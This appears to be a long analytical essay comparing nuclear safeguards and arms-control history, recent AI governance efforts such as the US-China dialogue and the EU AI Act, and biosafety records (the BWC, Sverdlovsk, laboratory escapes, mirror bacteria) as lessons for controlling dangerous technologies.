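The inspectors also depend heavily on intelligence agencies. The IAEA has investigated secret nuclear facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran it acted mainly on their tips, and in Iraq it had special powers after the war. It has never begun such an investigation mainly through its own routine work. The agencies still need inspectors, because few governments would accept an accusation based only on a rival's secret sources.

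### Iran up to November 2026

The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in June 2025, just before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that until then inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily. They knew Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent that weapons typically use. About 265 kg of that is uranium-235, which is between ten and eleven significant quantities. This matches Grossi's warning, in WTOP News' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026), that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran, which denies wanting any, decided to build them.

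Since the strikes, Iran has let inspectors into the Bushehr power plant but not the bombed sites. War broke out again on 28 February 2026, with further attacks on nuclear facilities. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, for the first time in twenty years. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely, since Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto any sanctions.

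In a report of 13 November, the IAEA still could not say where the 440.9 kg was, or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. It was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", but it did not find that Iran had diverted anything. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA has still not confirmed exactly where it is. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, reports that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors were due the next day, when the bombing began.

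Iran's ambassador to the IAEA says that safe access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible", and Iran has told the agency that inspections can't resume while it is under American military threat. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes. Iran has reasons to keep others uncertain about its stockpile, so these claims can't be taken at face value. But safeguards require a country to reveal where its most valuable plants are, and it has less reason to cooperate if it expects them to be bombed.

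Iran's case casts more doubt on the inspection system's ability to survive a war than on its ability to detect diversion at declared sites. Inspectors had measured and reported the stockpile as it grew. The strikes damaged the plants but also led to the loss of the best public source of information about the uranium.

### How much scarcity explains

Most countries have never tried to build a bomb. Of the more than 180 NPT members without nuclear weapons, only seven tried while they were members. Some of the rest could not have made the fissile material, but a lack of material can't be what stops Japan, which owns tonnes of separated plutonium, or Germany and the Netherlands, which have enrichment plants. These three countries have American protection, a lot of trade to lose, and many voters who dislike nuclear weapons.

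The United States could also threaten to withdraw its protection from allies that sought a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on that protection, both worked towards a bomb and stopped under American pressure. Sanctions alone have been less effective. They probably helped persuade Iran to accept the 2015 agreement that limited its nuclear work, but they did not stop Pakistan or North Korea, whose leaders were willing to accept the economic damage to get the bomb.

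The scarcity of fissile material mattered most for countries that wanted a bomb and had no ally able to talk them out of it. Iraq and Libya had oil money and spent years trying to get fissile material without making enough for a weapon. Even Pakistan, with stolen designs, needed more than a decade. On this evidence, alliances and a lack of interest kept most countries from trying, and scarcity slowed the rest enough for other governments to notice and stop several of them.

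Alliances also helped limit the spread of the bomb, and they can weaken even if fissile material remains as hard to make. SIPRI reports that relations between the United States and its allies are fraying, and that several European countries, including Germany, want nuclear-sharing arrangements with France and Britain. If rich countries with nuclear industries lost confidence in American protection, the difficulty of making fissile material would not hold them back for long.

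The difficulty of making bomb material also matters for the argument from survival. Diplomats and inspectors deserve credit for safeguards, but that difficulty was luck. If people could have made the material at home from common substances, the same treaties and inspections would have been nearly useless.

### The properties that made control possible

Another technology can be controlled in the same way only to the extent that it shares these properties:

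- It needs a scarce input. Inspectors can follow a few kilograms of plutonium, but they can't follow an idea.
- Production is detectable. Fissile material comes from large plants, and both the plants and the material leave traces.
- There are few legitimate users. Power companies and research reactors need nuclear material, but most businesses don't, so checking about 1,400 facilities a year covers much of the world's safeguarded nuclear industry.
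- States own the facilities or license them closely, which gives inspectors one government to hold responsible.
- Nobody can copy it. A thief who takes a kilogram of plutonium leaves the owner a kilogram short, which is why accounting works at all.

The last property, that the material cannot be copied, may be the most important, because the other controls lose much of their value once copies are easy to make. Khan's centrifuge drawings could be copied, so he could sell them to one customer after another. His customers then had to buy or build thousands of precise machines, which gave intelligence agencies something to look for. Agencies would not get this second chance with a technology that people could copy and use straight away. Advanced AI chips have some of the properties on this list, but a finished AI model is a file that can easily be copied.

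## How long nuclear treaties and inspections took to arrive

Governments took decades to build the treaties and inspections that now govern nuclear weapons. American officials drew up a plan for international control within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima, but the IAEA did not open until 1957. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to cut their long-range weapons until 1991, after they had built tens of thousands of warheads.

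| Year | Step | Years since 1945 | Warheads worldwide (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Acheson-Lilienthal report and Baruch Plan | 1 | 10 |
| 1949 | First Soviet test | 4 | 170 |
| 1957 | IAEA founded | 12 | 6,000 |
| 1963 | Washington-Moscow hotline, and a ban on all but underground tests | 18 | Over 30,000 |
| 1968 | NPT signed (in force from 1970) | 23 | Nearly 40,000 |
| 1972 | SALT I, the first limits on long-range missiles | 27 | 40,000 |
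| 1987 | INF Treaty, which banned a whole class of shorter-range missiles | 42 | Over 60,000 |
| 1991 | START, the first cuts in long-range weapons | 46 | 50,000 |
| 1997 | Additional Protocol | 52 | 30,000 |

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the number of nuclear warheads grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Later totals are less certain, partly because only some estimates include retired weapons awaiting dismantling. The number peaked in about 1986, about 23 years after the superpowers began signing nuclear agreements with each other.

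### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 was largely the work of Robert Oppenheimer and a few other consultants. They thought inspections alone would not stop a country from making bombs in secret, so they proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could help make a weapon. The authority would spread the plants among several countries so that no single country would have them all if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and American-Soviet cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

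Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman sent to present the plan, made it much tougher. Joshua Williams (2005) recalls that Baruch opened his speech at the UN on 14 June by telling delegates they had come to choose "between the quick and the dead". Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, that no country could veto. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as the first step, while the United States kept its bombs until the end. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to go on playing.

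The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy them all within three months. The United States would have had to disarm first, and Soviet violators would have been punished only under Soviet law. In the December vote, ten countries supported Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that any of several causes would probably have been enough. The hardest to remove was a conflict between openness and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to strike. Carrying out an agreement in stages made this worse, because whichever side disclosed or disarmed first would be vulnerable if the other then pulled out.

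Neither leadership wanted a deal badly enough to take that risk. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials saw the bomb as a source of diplomatic leverage and expected the United States to be the only country with it for a long time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought Soviet industry was far too crude to copy it soon. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union did so in just under five.

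Baruch's own judgement was poor too. He put much of his effort into abolishing the veto, though it hardly mattered, since countries facing a serious violation could go to war without a UN vote. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They think it would have needed a very different world to succeed, such as one in which Stalin died in 1945 or the two powers were equally strong. Their judgement is tentative because they know much less about Soviet thinking than American, and this is a single case. It does fit the later events that *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a forum post, recounts. The haggling went on until the Soviet test of 1949, and the UN's atomic commission closed in 1952.

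The failure of early talks on international control suggests that institutions need to do more than recognise a danger in time. Governments held those talks when the world had about ten atomic bombs, all of them American. Scientists had warned of an arms race before the first test, and many officials believed them.

### What made later treaties possible

By the late 1960s the superpowers could destroy each other, which removed some of the obstacles of 1946. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a work included in Hatz's review, argue that the NPT became possible only once both were vulnerable and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that limits on the superpowers' own arsenals were delayed because the Soviet Union would not discuss them until it had caught up. Two roughly equal powers can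 also give up the same thing at the same time, so neither has to go first.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis and signed the test ban less than ten months after it. The crisis made agreement more urgent, but the two governments had been negotiating about tests since 1958, and radioactive fallout had alarmed the public for years, so the crisis probably sped up a treaty that was already partly worked out. They also finished quickly because they left underground tests out of the ban, having failed to agree on how many inspections banning them would require.

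Satellites eased the conflict between openness and security because they let each side check the other without sending inspectors onto its missile bases. American spy satellites began returning photographs in 1960, and under SALT I the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other from orbit and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Missile silos and submarines are large enough to be hard to hide, but a satellite can't count the warheads inside a missile. SALT I froze the number of launchers, and both countries responded by fitting more warheads to each missile. The world total of nuclear warheads rose by about half over the next fifteen years.

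*Cold War to Code War*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, acknowledges that the SALT agreements didn't shrink the arsenals but says they prepared the way for later treaties. That seems fair, though the preparation was slow. Between the first and second rounds of talks, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* presented the plan's failure in 1946 as a guide for the SALT II negotiators. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in 1979, but the Senate never ratified it. Inspectors did not visit missile bases until the INF Treaty, 41 years after Baruch's speech, and by then Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy on much more than weapons.

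The Additional Protocol also followed a shock, the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme after the 1991 war. Although the need was obvious, governments took six years to agree on a text, and each country still had to decide whether to accept it.

### Two readings of the timeline

An optimist can point out that the superpowers built these treaties and inspections while they remained enemies. In May 1972 President Nixon ordered the mining of Haiphong, a North Vietnamese harbour that Soviet ships were using, and eighteen days later he signed SALT I in Moscow. Rivals can evidently agree on something that makes both safer without trusting each other, or even ceasing to fight each other's allies.

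A pessimist can point out that something other than arms control prevented war during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. The world had nearly 30,000 warheads, but no hotline, no limits on missiles and no treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. One of Khrushchev's most important letters took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy.

The two readings are compatible, because one is about whether rivals can build institutions and the other is about whether they do so in time. Treaties can't explain how humanity got through the first 18 years of the nuclear age, so anyone who credits good management with those years has to point to something else, such as separate sensors or careful leaders. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 also came after SALT I. Limiting missile launchers doesn't stop a computer chip from failing, though calmer relations may make people less likely to believe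 a false alarm.

Nuclear treaties and inspections were useful even though they arrived late. They gave the superpowers a way to cut their excessively large arsenals and gave most other countries a reason not to start building nuclear weapons. But late institutions can help only if no earlier disaster has killed everyone.

### New START and the loss of limits

Nuclear treaties and inspections can also end. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating the latter. New START, in force from 2011, was the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* gives its limits as 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed delivery systems on each side, with inspections to check them. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic,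 Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Nothing binding has replaced New START. Russia offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year and says that Washington never replied. Two days after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. Those six months ended in August. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that negotiations had still not begun and said he expected them to be long.

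The Trump administration wants China in any new agreement. Tuổi Trẻ's *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm* reports that on 19 October Trump was open to discussing disarmament with Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping if the three met at a summit in China in November. Including China makes some sense because its arsenal is growing. But the United States and Russia have about 87 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons, and China has little reason to accept limits while it is so far behind, as was true of the Soviet Union before 1970. Russia wants British and French weapons included as well. France announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

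The United States and Russia may not rush to build more weapons now that New START has ended, since warheads are expensive and both can still count silos by satellite. But both have lost reliable information about how many warheads each missile carries, and military planners who lack that information tend to assume the worst. The first limits were agreed 27 years after Hiroshima. Less than a year after New START ended, replacing it also looks likely to take a long time.

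### The AI timetable

Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, governments have had four years to respond to AI, about as long as the American monopoly on the bomb lasted. They have produced something at each of three levels.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits leading American AI companies to internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. The government's capacity for testing is also small. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models for the American government, and Ferguson puts its budget at $10 million, about a fifteenth of what the IAEA spends on verification.

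The European Union has gone further, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models for breaking the EU's AI Act. The Act covers any company that sells its models in Europe. Ferguson overlooks this in doubting that European rules can have much effect when Europe has only one notable AI company. A better reason for doubt is that the Commission has not yet shown that it would use these powers against a large American company over Washington's objections.

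The main development between governments is a dialogue between the United States and China. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the agreement in September, and The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported a warm Chinese response. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents and expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report on his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that he wanted no illusions about the two countries' differences.

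Later that month Trump met Xi in China. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This was a broader promise than the 2024 one about nuclear launches, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

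The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline only after 18 years and the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and China are setting up a warning channel for AI after four years, without an AI crisis on that scale. But AI still has no counterpart to SALT I, the first agreement to limit the nuclear weapons each superpower could have.

The response to AI looks slower when measured against the pace of the technology. Ferguson suggests that the AI computing power a given sum buys doubles every 12 to 16 months. At that rate it grows eight to sixteen times in four years, and more than ten thousand times in the 18 years it took to set up the hotline. Leads over competitors are also shorter than they were with nuclear weapons. Anthropic expected others to take six to 18 months to match its Mythos model, which can find and exploit flaws in much of the world's software.

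But nuclear weapons also multiplied quickly, from about ten warheads in 1946 to over 30,000 in 1963. The total doubled roughly every 18 months, not much slower than the figure for AI hardware. Humanity survived those 17 years with almost no treaties, so fast growth alone doesn't prove that late institutions are fatal. However, once a country could certainly destroy its enemy after being attacked, more warheads gained it little, which made limits easier to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe, by contrast, see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. If there isn't one, rivals may never reach the kind of balance that made SALT I possible.

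### Agreeing in advance

Several proposals aim to avoid a similarly long delay by reaching agreements before the most dangerous AI systems exist. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) presents an initiative whose organisers want governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together before today's choices limit later ones.

Nuclear history has some encouraging examples of agreement in advance. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 kept weapons off the continent, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit. Both were agreed before anyone had put nuclear weapons in those places, and both are still in force. They were easier to agree on than the Baruch Plan because nobody had to surrender a weapon they already had. These examples suggest that agreement in advance works best for things that no government has yet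 done and none is desperate to do.

Giving AI control over nuclear weapons fits that description fairly well. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls on the major nuclear powers to commit formally to human control over any decision to use these weapons. He also wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Kimball thinks the existing principle of a human in the loop is necessary but too vague, since governments have not agreed on what it means or how to hold anyone to it. His proposals have a better chance of being adopted than most because they are modest.

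Limits on the most capable AI models would be much harder, because companies already have these models and earn money from them. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, still want to put AI under international control, reviving the idea behind the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They accept that this would require governments to give up a great deal of sovereignty, which governments refused to do in 1946.

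Ferguson argued for an early détente, a deliberate relaxation of tension, in June 2026, before the two governments had announced their dialogue. He compares the present to the years of the American nuclear monopoly. China is behind in AI, fears an American cyberattack, and might respond by seizing control of Taiwan, which makes nearly all the most advanced chips. He therefore thinks the two countries should negotiate now instead of waiting for a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. They would use their joint lead to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the NPT limits the spread of nuclear weapons. AI companies would make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

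Ferguson argues that China needs an agreement because it is behind. But the Soviet Union was also behind in 1946, and it had at least as much to fear, since American generals and newspaper columnists were openly discussing attacking it before it could build a bomb. Stalin decided to catch up rather than negotiate, and Xi might do the same. Ferguson would presumably answer that the United States should offer better terms than Baruch did. That is sensible, but he doubts that the current administration is capable of the restraint this would take.

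The proposal to stop dangerous models from spreading is more promising than a limit on what the United States and China build for themselves. The superpowers signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) four years before SALT I, because keeping the bomb from others was easier than giving up any of their own. Washington and Beijing both have reason to fear a criminal gang with a model like Mythos. But Anthropic estimates that others will have such a model within 18 months, and the NPT took nearly three years to negotiate after the first American draft.

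## Laboratory pathogens and biological weapons

In April 1972, a month before the superpowers signed SALT I, they and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which went much further by banning germ weapons altogether. But the treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years. Laboratories have also let dangerous pathogens escape many times. No accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion, whereas people have survived dangerous pathogens despite repeated failures to contain them.

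### Why pathogens are harder to control than plutonium

Governments could control fissile material because it is scarce, leaves traces and comes from a few large plants. Pathogens have none of these properties. They reproduce, so a thief can take a sample without noticeably reducing the owner's stock, which makes the accounting that works for plutonium nearly useless.

The equipment reveals little either, because vaccine factories, hospitals and universities use it too. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* puts the number of laboratories at the second-highest safety level at several thousand worldwide. The United States alone had 1,362 in 2008, about the number of nuclear facilities that the IAEA checks in a year.

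Governments also want the technology to spread. *BWC Article X* (2025) explains that the convention obliges its members to make biology as widely accessible as possible for peaceful purposes. The NPT makes a similar promise about nuclear power, but with safeguards. The BWC also lets members keep dangerous pathogens for vaccines and other peaceful work. A laboratory's legality can therefore depend on what its staff intend to do, which no instrument can measure.

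### Rules that scientists made for themselves

Laboratories follow safety rules graded from level 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, to level 4, for the deadliest pathogens. At level 4, staff work in sealed suits or with sealed cabinets. The world had 38 laboratories at this level around 2010.

Biologists brought about some of the improvements in laboratory safety. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, credit Asilomar with improving laboratory practice well beyond DNA research, for example by drawing attention to the danger of sucking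 liquids into a tube by mouth. The disasters that people feared from combining DNA never came. The episode is good evidence that scientists can agree to pause and assess risky work, but much weaker evidence that the pause prevented any harm.

In 2011 two laboratories submitted papers on bird flu viruses that they had altered to spread more easily among mammals. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results at that stage because they might be misused. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* reports that in early 2012 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which lasted more than eight months. The American government later suspended funding for some research of this kind, and the suspension was in force in 2015. These pauses gave people time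 to argue about the rules, but the altered viruses already existed when they began.

Companies that make DNA to order could screen those orders, which would be closer to the controls on fissile material. A company can compare an order with the genomes of dangerous pathogens and refuse to fill it if they match. But this helps only if nearly all companies do it, and it does nothing about pathogens that laboratories already have.

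### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before he signed the BWC. The convention took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The Soviet Union joined it but kept making biological weapons. *The reemergent 1977 H1N1 strain and the gain-of-function debate* (Rozo and Gronvall, 2015) reports that the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of scientists working on them in the late 1970s.

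In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States. Several American scientists who heard them, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, thought it plausible but wanted more evidence.

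The investigators could not begin until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they interviewed families, read gravestones and used pathologists' notes. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived. They could work out where 66 of these 77 people had probably been during the day in the first week of April 1979, and 60 of those had been in a narrow strip running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city, in line with the wind on 2 April.

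An official list used to compensate families has 68 names, though Meselson and colleagues excluded three because later tests did not support a diagnosis of anthrax. Other estimates are higher, but this list is the best evidence of how many people died. Boris Yeltsin, who was the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, reportedly said in May 1992 that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". Officials at the laboratory still maintained that they had been working on a vaccine. This was a useful excuse because the convention permits vaccine research.

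Sverdlovsk is strong evidence against relying on a ban that nobody can check. It took thirteen years to settle the matter, even though the Soviet programme was enormous, an accident had killed dozens of people in a large city, and Western governments suspected the truth within about a year. IAEA inspectors also missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, but the agency could at least change its inspections afterwards.

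Negotiators spent much of the 1990s trying to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), but the talks collapsed in 2001. A working group has been trying again since 2022. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes plans for a body to review new science and another to help members cooperate. The group's chairman opened its August session by citing reports that people had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature.

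By the end of that month, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft. That figure overstates the progress, since much of the remaining text on verification concerned what future talks might cover. Adopting the draft would still leave the convention without inspectors. Any member can also block the report, and Iran and Russia have raised objections. The group has five working days left to finish, in a last session scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the conference that created the group, warning that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The convention's members will hold a full review in 2027, and the next is not due until 2032.

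### Escapes from laboratories

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox on 11 September 1978, after vaccination had stopped its natural spread everywhere. As Time recounts, she worked above a laboratory that kept the virus. Her mother caught it from her and recovered, and health officials quarantined her contacts. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a service duct, but other experts disputed this, and a court acquitted the university of breaking safety law. The university had had twelve years to act on a fairly clear warning from 1966, when a milder outbreak also began with a photographer who worked at the medical school, which housed a smallpox laboratory then too.

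A year before Parker's death, a strain of H1N1 influenza that had disappeared in the 1950s reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Its genes were nearly identical to those of strains from around 1950. A virus circulating among people would have changed much more in that time, so it had almost certainly spent the years in a freezer. Rozo and Gronvall consider three explanations:

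- A laboratory accident released it. This theory became popular during the dispute over research on altered viruses.
- It escaped from a trial of a live vaccine. Some samples had a trait that researchers look for when they weaken a virus for a vaccine, which supports this theory.
- Someone released it deliberately as a weapon. The Soviet Union had a weapons programme, but there is no direct evidence that it released this virus.

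None of these theories is proven. A vaccine trial seems at least as likely as a laboratory accident, and it would not reflect much better on the people in charge. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* notes that in April 1976 experts meeting at the World Health Organization urged extreme caution about live vaccines made from another H1N1 strain. If either theory is right, people started a worldwide epidemic by mistake. The epidemic was mostly mild, partly because many older people were already immune.

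*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) describes six laboratory workers who caught the coronavirus disease SARS after the deadly 2003 outbreak ended. In Singapore, a student caught it from samples that were supposed to contain only West Nile virus. In Taiwan, a scientist at a biosafety level 4 laboratory cleaned up a spill badly because he was in a hurry to travel, then flew to a conference while infected. The other four caught it at one institute in Beijing. Only one of the six, a student in Beijing, is known to have started an outbreak outside the laboratory. That outbreak infected seven others and killed her mother, and the authorities quarantined more than 700 people to stop it.

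The quarantines worked, and the health officials deserve credit. SARS was also fairly easy to contain, because people seldom spread it before they felt ill. The virus that causes COVID-19 often spreads from people with no symptoms, so the same response would probably have failed against it.

Dhawan and colleagues list 70 escapes between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 infected people in the community and 29 caused deaths. These proportions exaggerate the danger of a typical accident, because accidents that infect nobody outside the laboratory are much less likely to be listed. But some cases were large. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and the resulting leak infected more than 10,000 people with brucellosis, apparently without killing anyone. A 1995 epidemic of a mosquito-borne brain disease in Venezuela and Colombia caused at least 100,000 cases and about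 300 deaths. The virus matched one that a local laboratory was using, and many investigators blamed an escape. Some became less sure when a very similar strain caused outbreaks after 2000, far from any laboratory that worked with it.

Nobody has established where COVID-19 came from. The World Health Organization's advisory group considers a natural jump from animals the best-supported explanation, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because it did not receive all the information it had asked for. Investigators have not identified an animal that passed the virus to people. The first known cluster of cases was in Wuhan, a city with two major coronavirus research centres. Neither fact shows that the virus escaped from a laboratory.

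If the virus came from animals, the worst laboratory escapes since the 1970s were serious but limited, apart from the mostly mild influenza of 1977. If it came from a laboratory, one accident killed millions of people, and nobody could reasonably call the field well managed.

### How often laboratory workers are infected

From 2004 to 2010, American laboratories working with the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins filed 639 reports of possible releases. Eleven involved infected workers, none of whom died or infected anyone else. About 10,600 people had permission to do this work in 2010. If the number was similar in the other years, about one in 6,800 was infected each year.

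That is a good safety record for the workers. It is less informative about the risk of epidemics, because it includes only eleven infections and many of these pathogens do not spread easily between people. The calculation used for nuclear close calls gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 24 per cent on the chance that such an infection spreads.

Canada requires laboratories to report accidents, which makes its figures more reliable than lists compiled from news stories. Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022*, counted 40 exposures in 2022, or 3.8 per 100 licences, with two suspected infections. El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022), in *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, examined nine incidents that led to infections. Most of the people infected were highly educated and experienced,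 so better training alone can't prevent such infections.

Worldwide figures are much less complete. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study that found 309 infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, 69.3 per cent of them linked to procedural mistakes. Manheim and Lewis found 71 serious incidents between 1975 and 2016, some of them deliberate. An earlier review of the medical literature had found only three of these. Workers who fear blame, laboratories that fear losing funding, and governments that fear embarrassment all have reason not to report accidents. People in aviation report accidents and learn from them, which people in biology do much less well.

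### Why nothing worse has happened

CBW Events credits the Biological Weapons Convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. This is plausible, because the ban made such weapons shameful to own and easier for governments to give up. But the Soviet programme grew under the treaty, and the United States gave up its biological weapons before the treaty existed. Most armies also had other reasons to avoid these weapons, which act slowly, can infect a country's own soldiers, and are a poor deterrent if a government has to deny having them.

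Terrorists have had more trouble with the technology itself. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, tried to attack Tokyo with anthrax in 1993 and failed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices. Of those with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed a core set of virus laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So few finished in either group that the hands-on work was clearly still a barrier, but the trial used models from mid-2025 and is weak evidence about more capable ones.

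People with the necessary skill seldom want to use it to kill. The anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people in the United States and killed five, are an exception. Manheim and Lewis point out that experience gained in research and access to a research laboratory's samples made the attack possible. The research was meant partly to protect people from anthrax.

The expected number of attackers is roughly

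people able to attack × share of them who want to

If 10,000 people are able to carry out a biological attack and one in 100,000 of them is willing, the expected number of people who are both is 0.1. If new tools, including AI models that anyone can download, raised the number of able people to a million, the expected number would be 10, even if people had become no more violent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a long period without attacks may not last. Attacks may have been rare so far because of difficulties that research is gradually reducing.

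Luck probably played a larger part in limiting the harm from accidents than from deliberate attacks. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so the Sverdlovsk outbreak could not become a pandemic. In 2004 and 2005 a testing programme mistakenly sent thousands of laboratories in 18 countries samples of an influenza virus that had stopped circulating in people in 1968. Nobody is known to have caught it. Health authorities ordered the samples destroyed once they realised the mistake, but laboratory staff had already handled some of them without knowing what they were.

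Natural pandemics have always left survivors, and no known laboratory escape has come close to threatening everyone. This record supports the modest claim that quarantine and safety rules can limit the damage from ordinary pathogens, but it is very weak evidence about a pathogen designed to be worse.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, and all known organisms use the same forms. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite ones. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reports that the main fear is that they could escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked.

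A few researchers had made mirror bacteria a long-term goal, partly out of curiosity and partly in the hope of producing new medicines. Some of the scientists behind the warning explained in Think Global Health that these benefits did not outweigh the danger. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes the warning as one about an existential risk to humanity.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which already existed and gave countries a strategic advantage when experts warned about them. Mirror bacteria are probably at least ten years away and seem to offer little benefit, so people have a rare chance to prevent the danger before anyone depends on the bacteria.

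One scientist told Chemistry World that he supported caution but did not think anyone could make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. The United Nations' scientific advisory board was more worried in March 2026. BBC Science Focus quotes its finding that "the ability to develop [mirror life] is growing", since laboratories have already made some of the basic parts.

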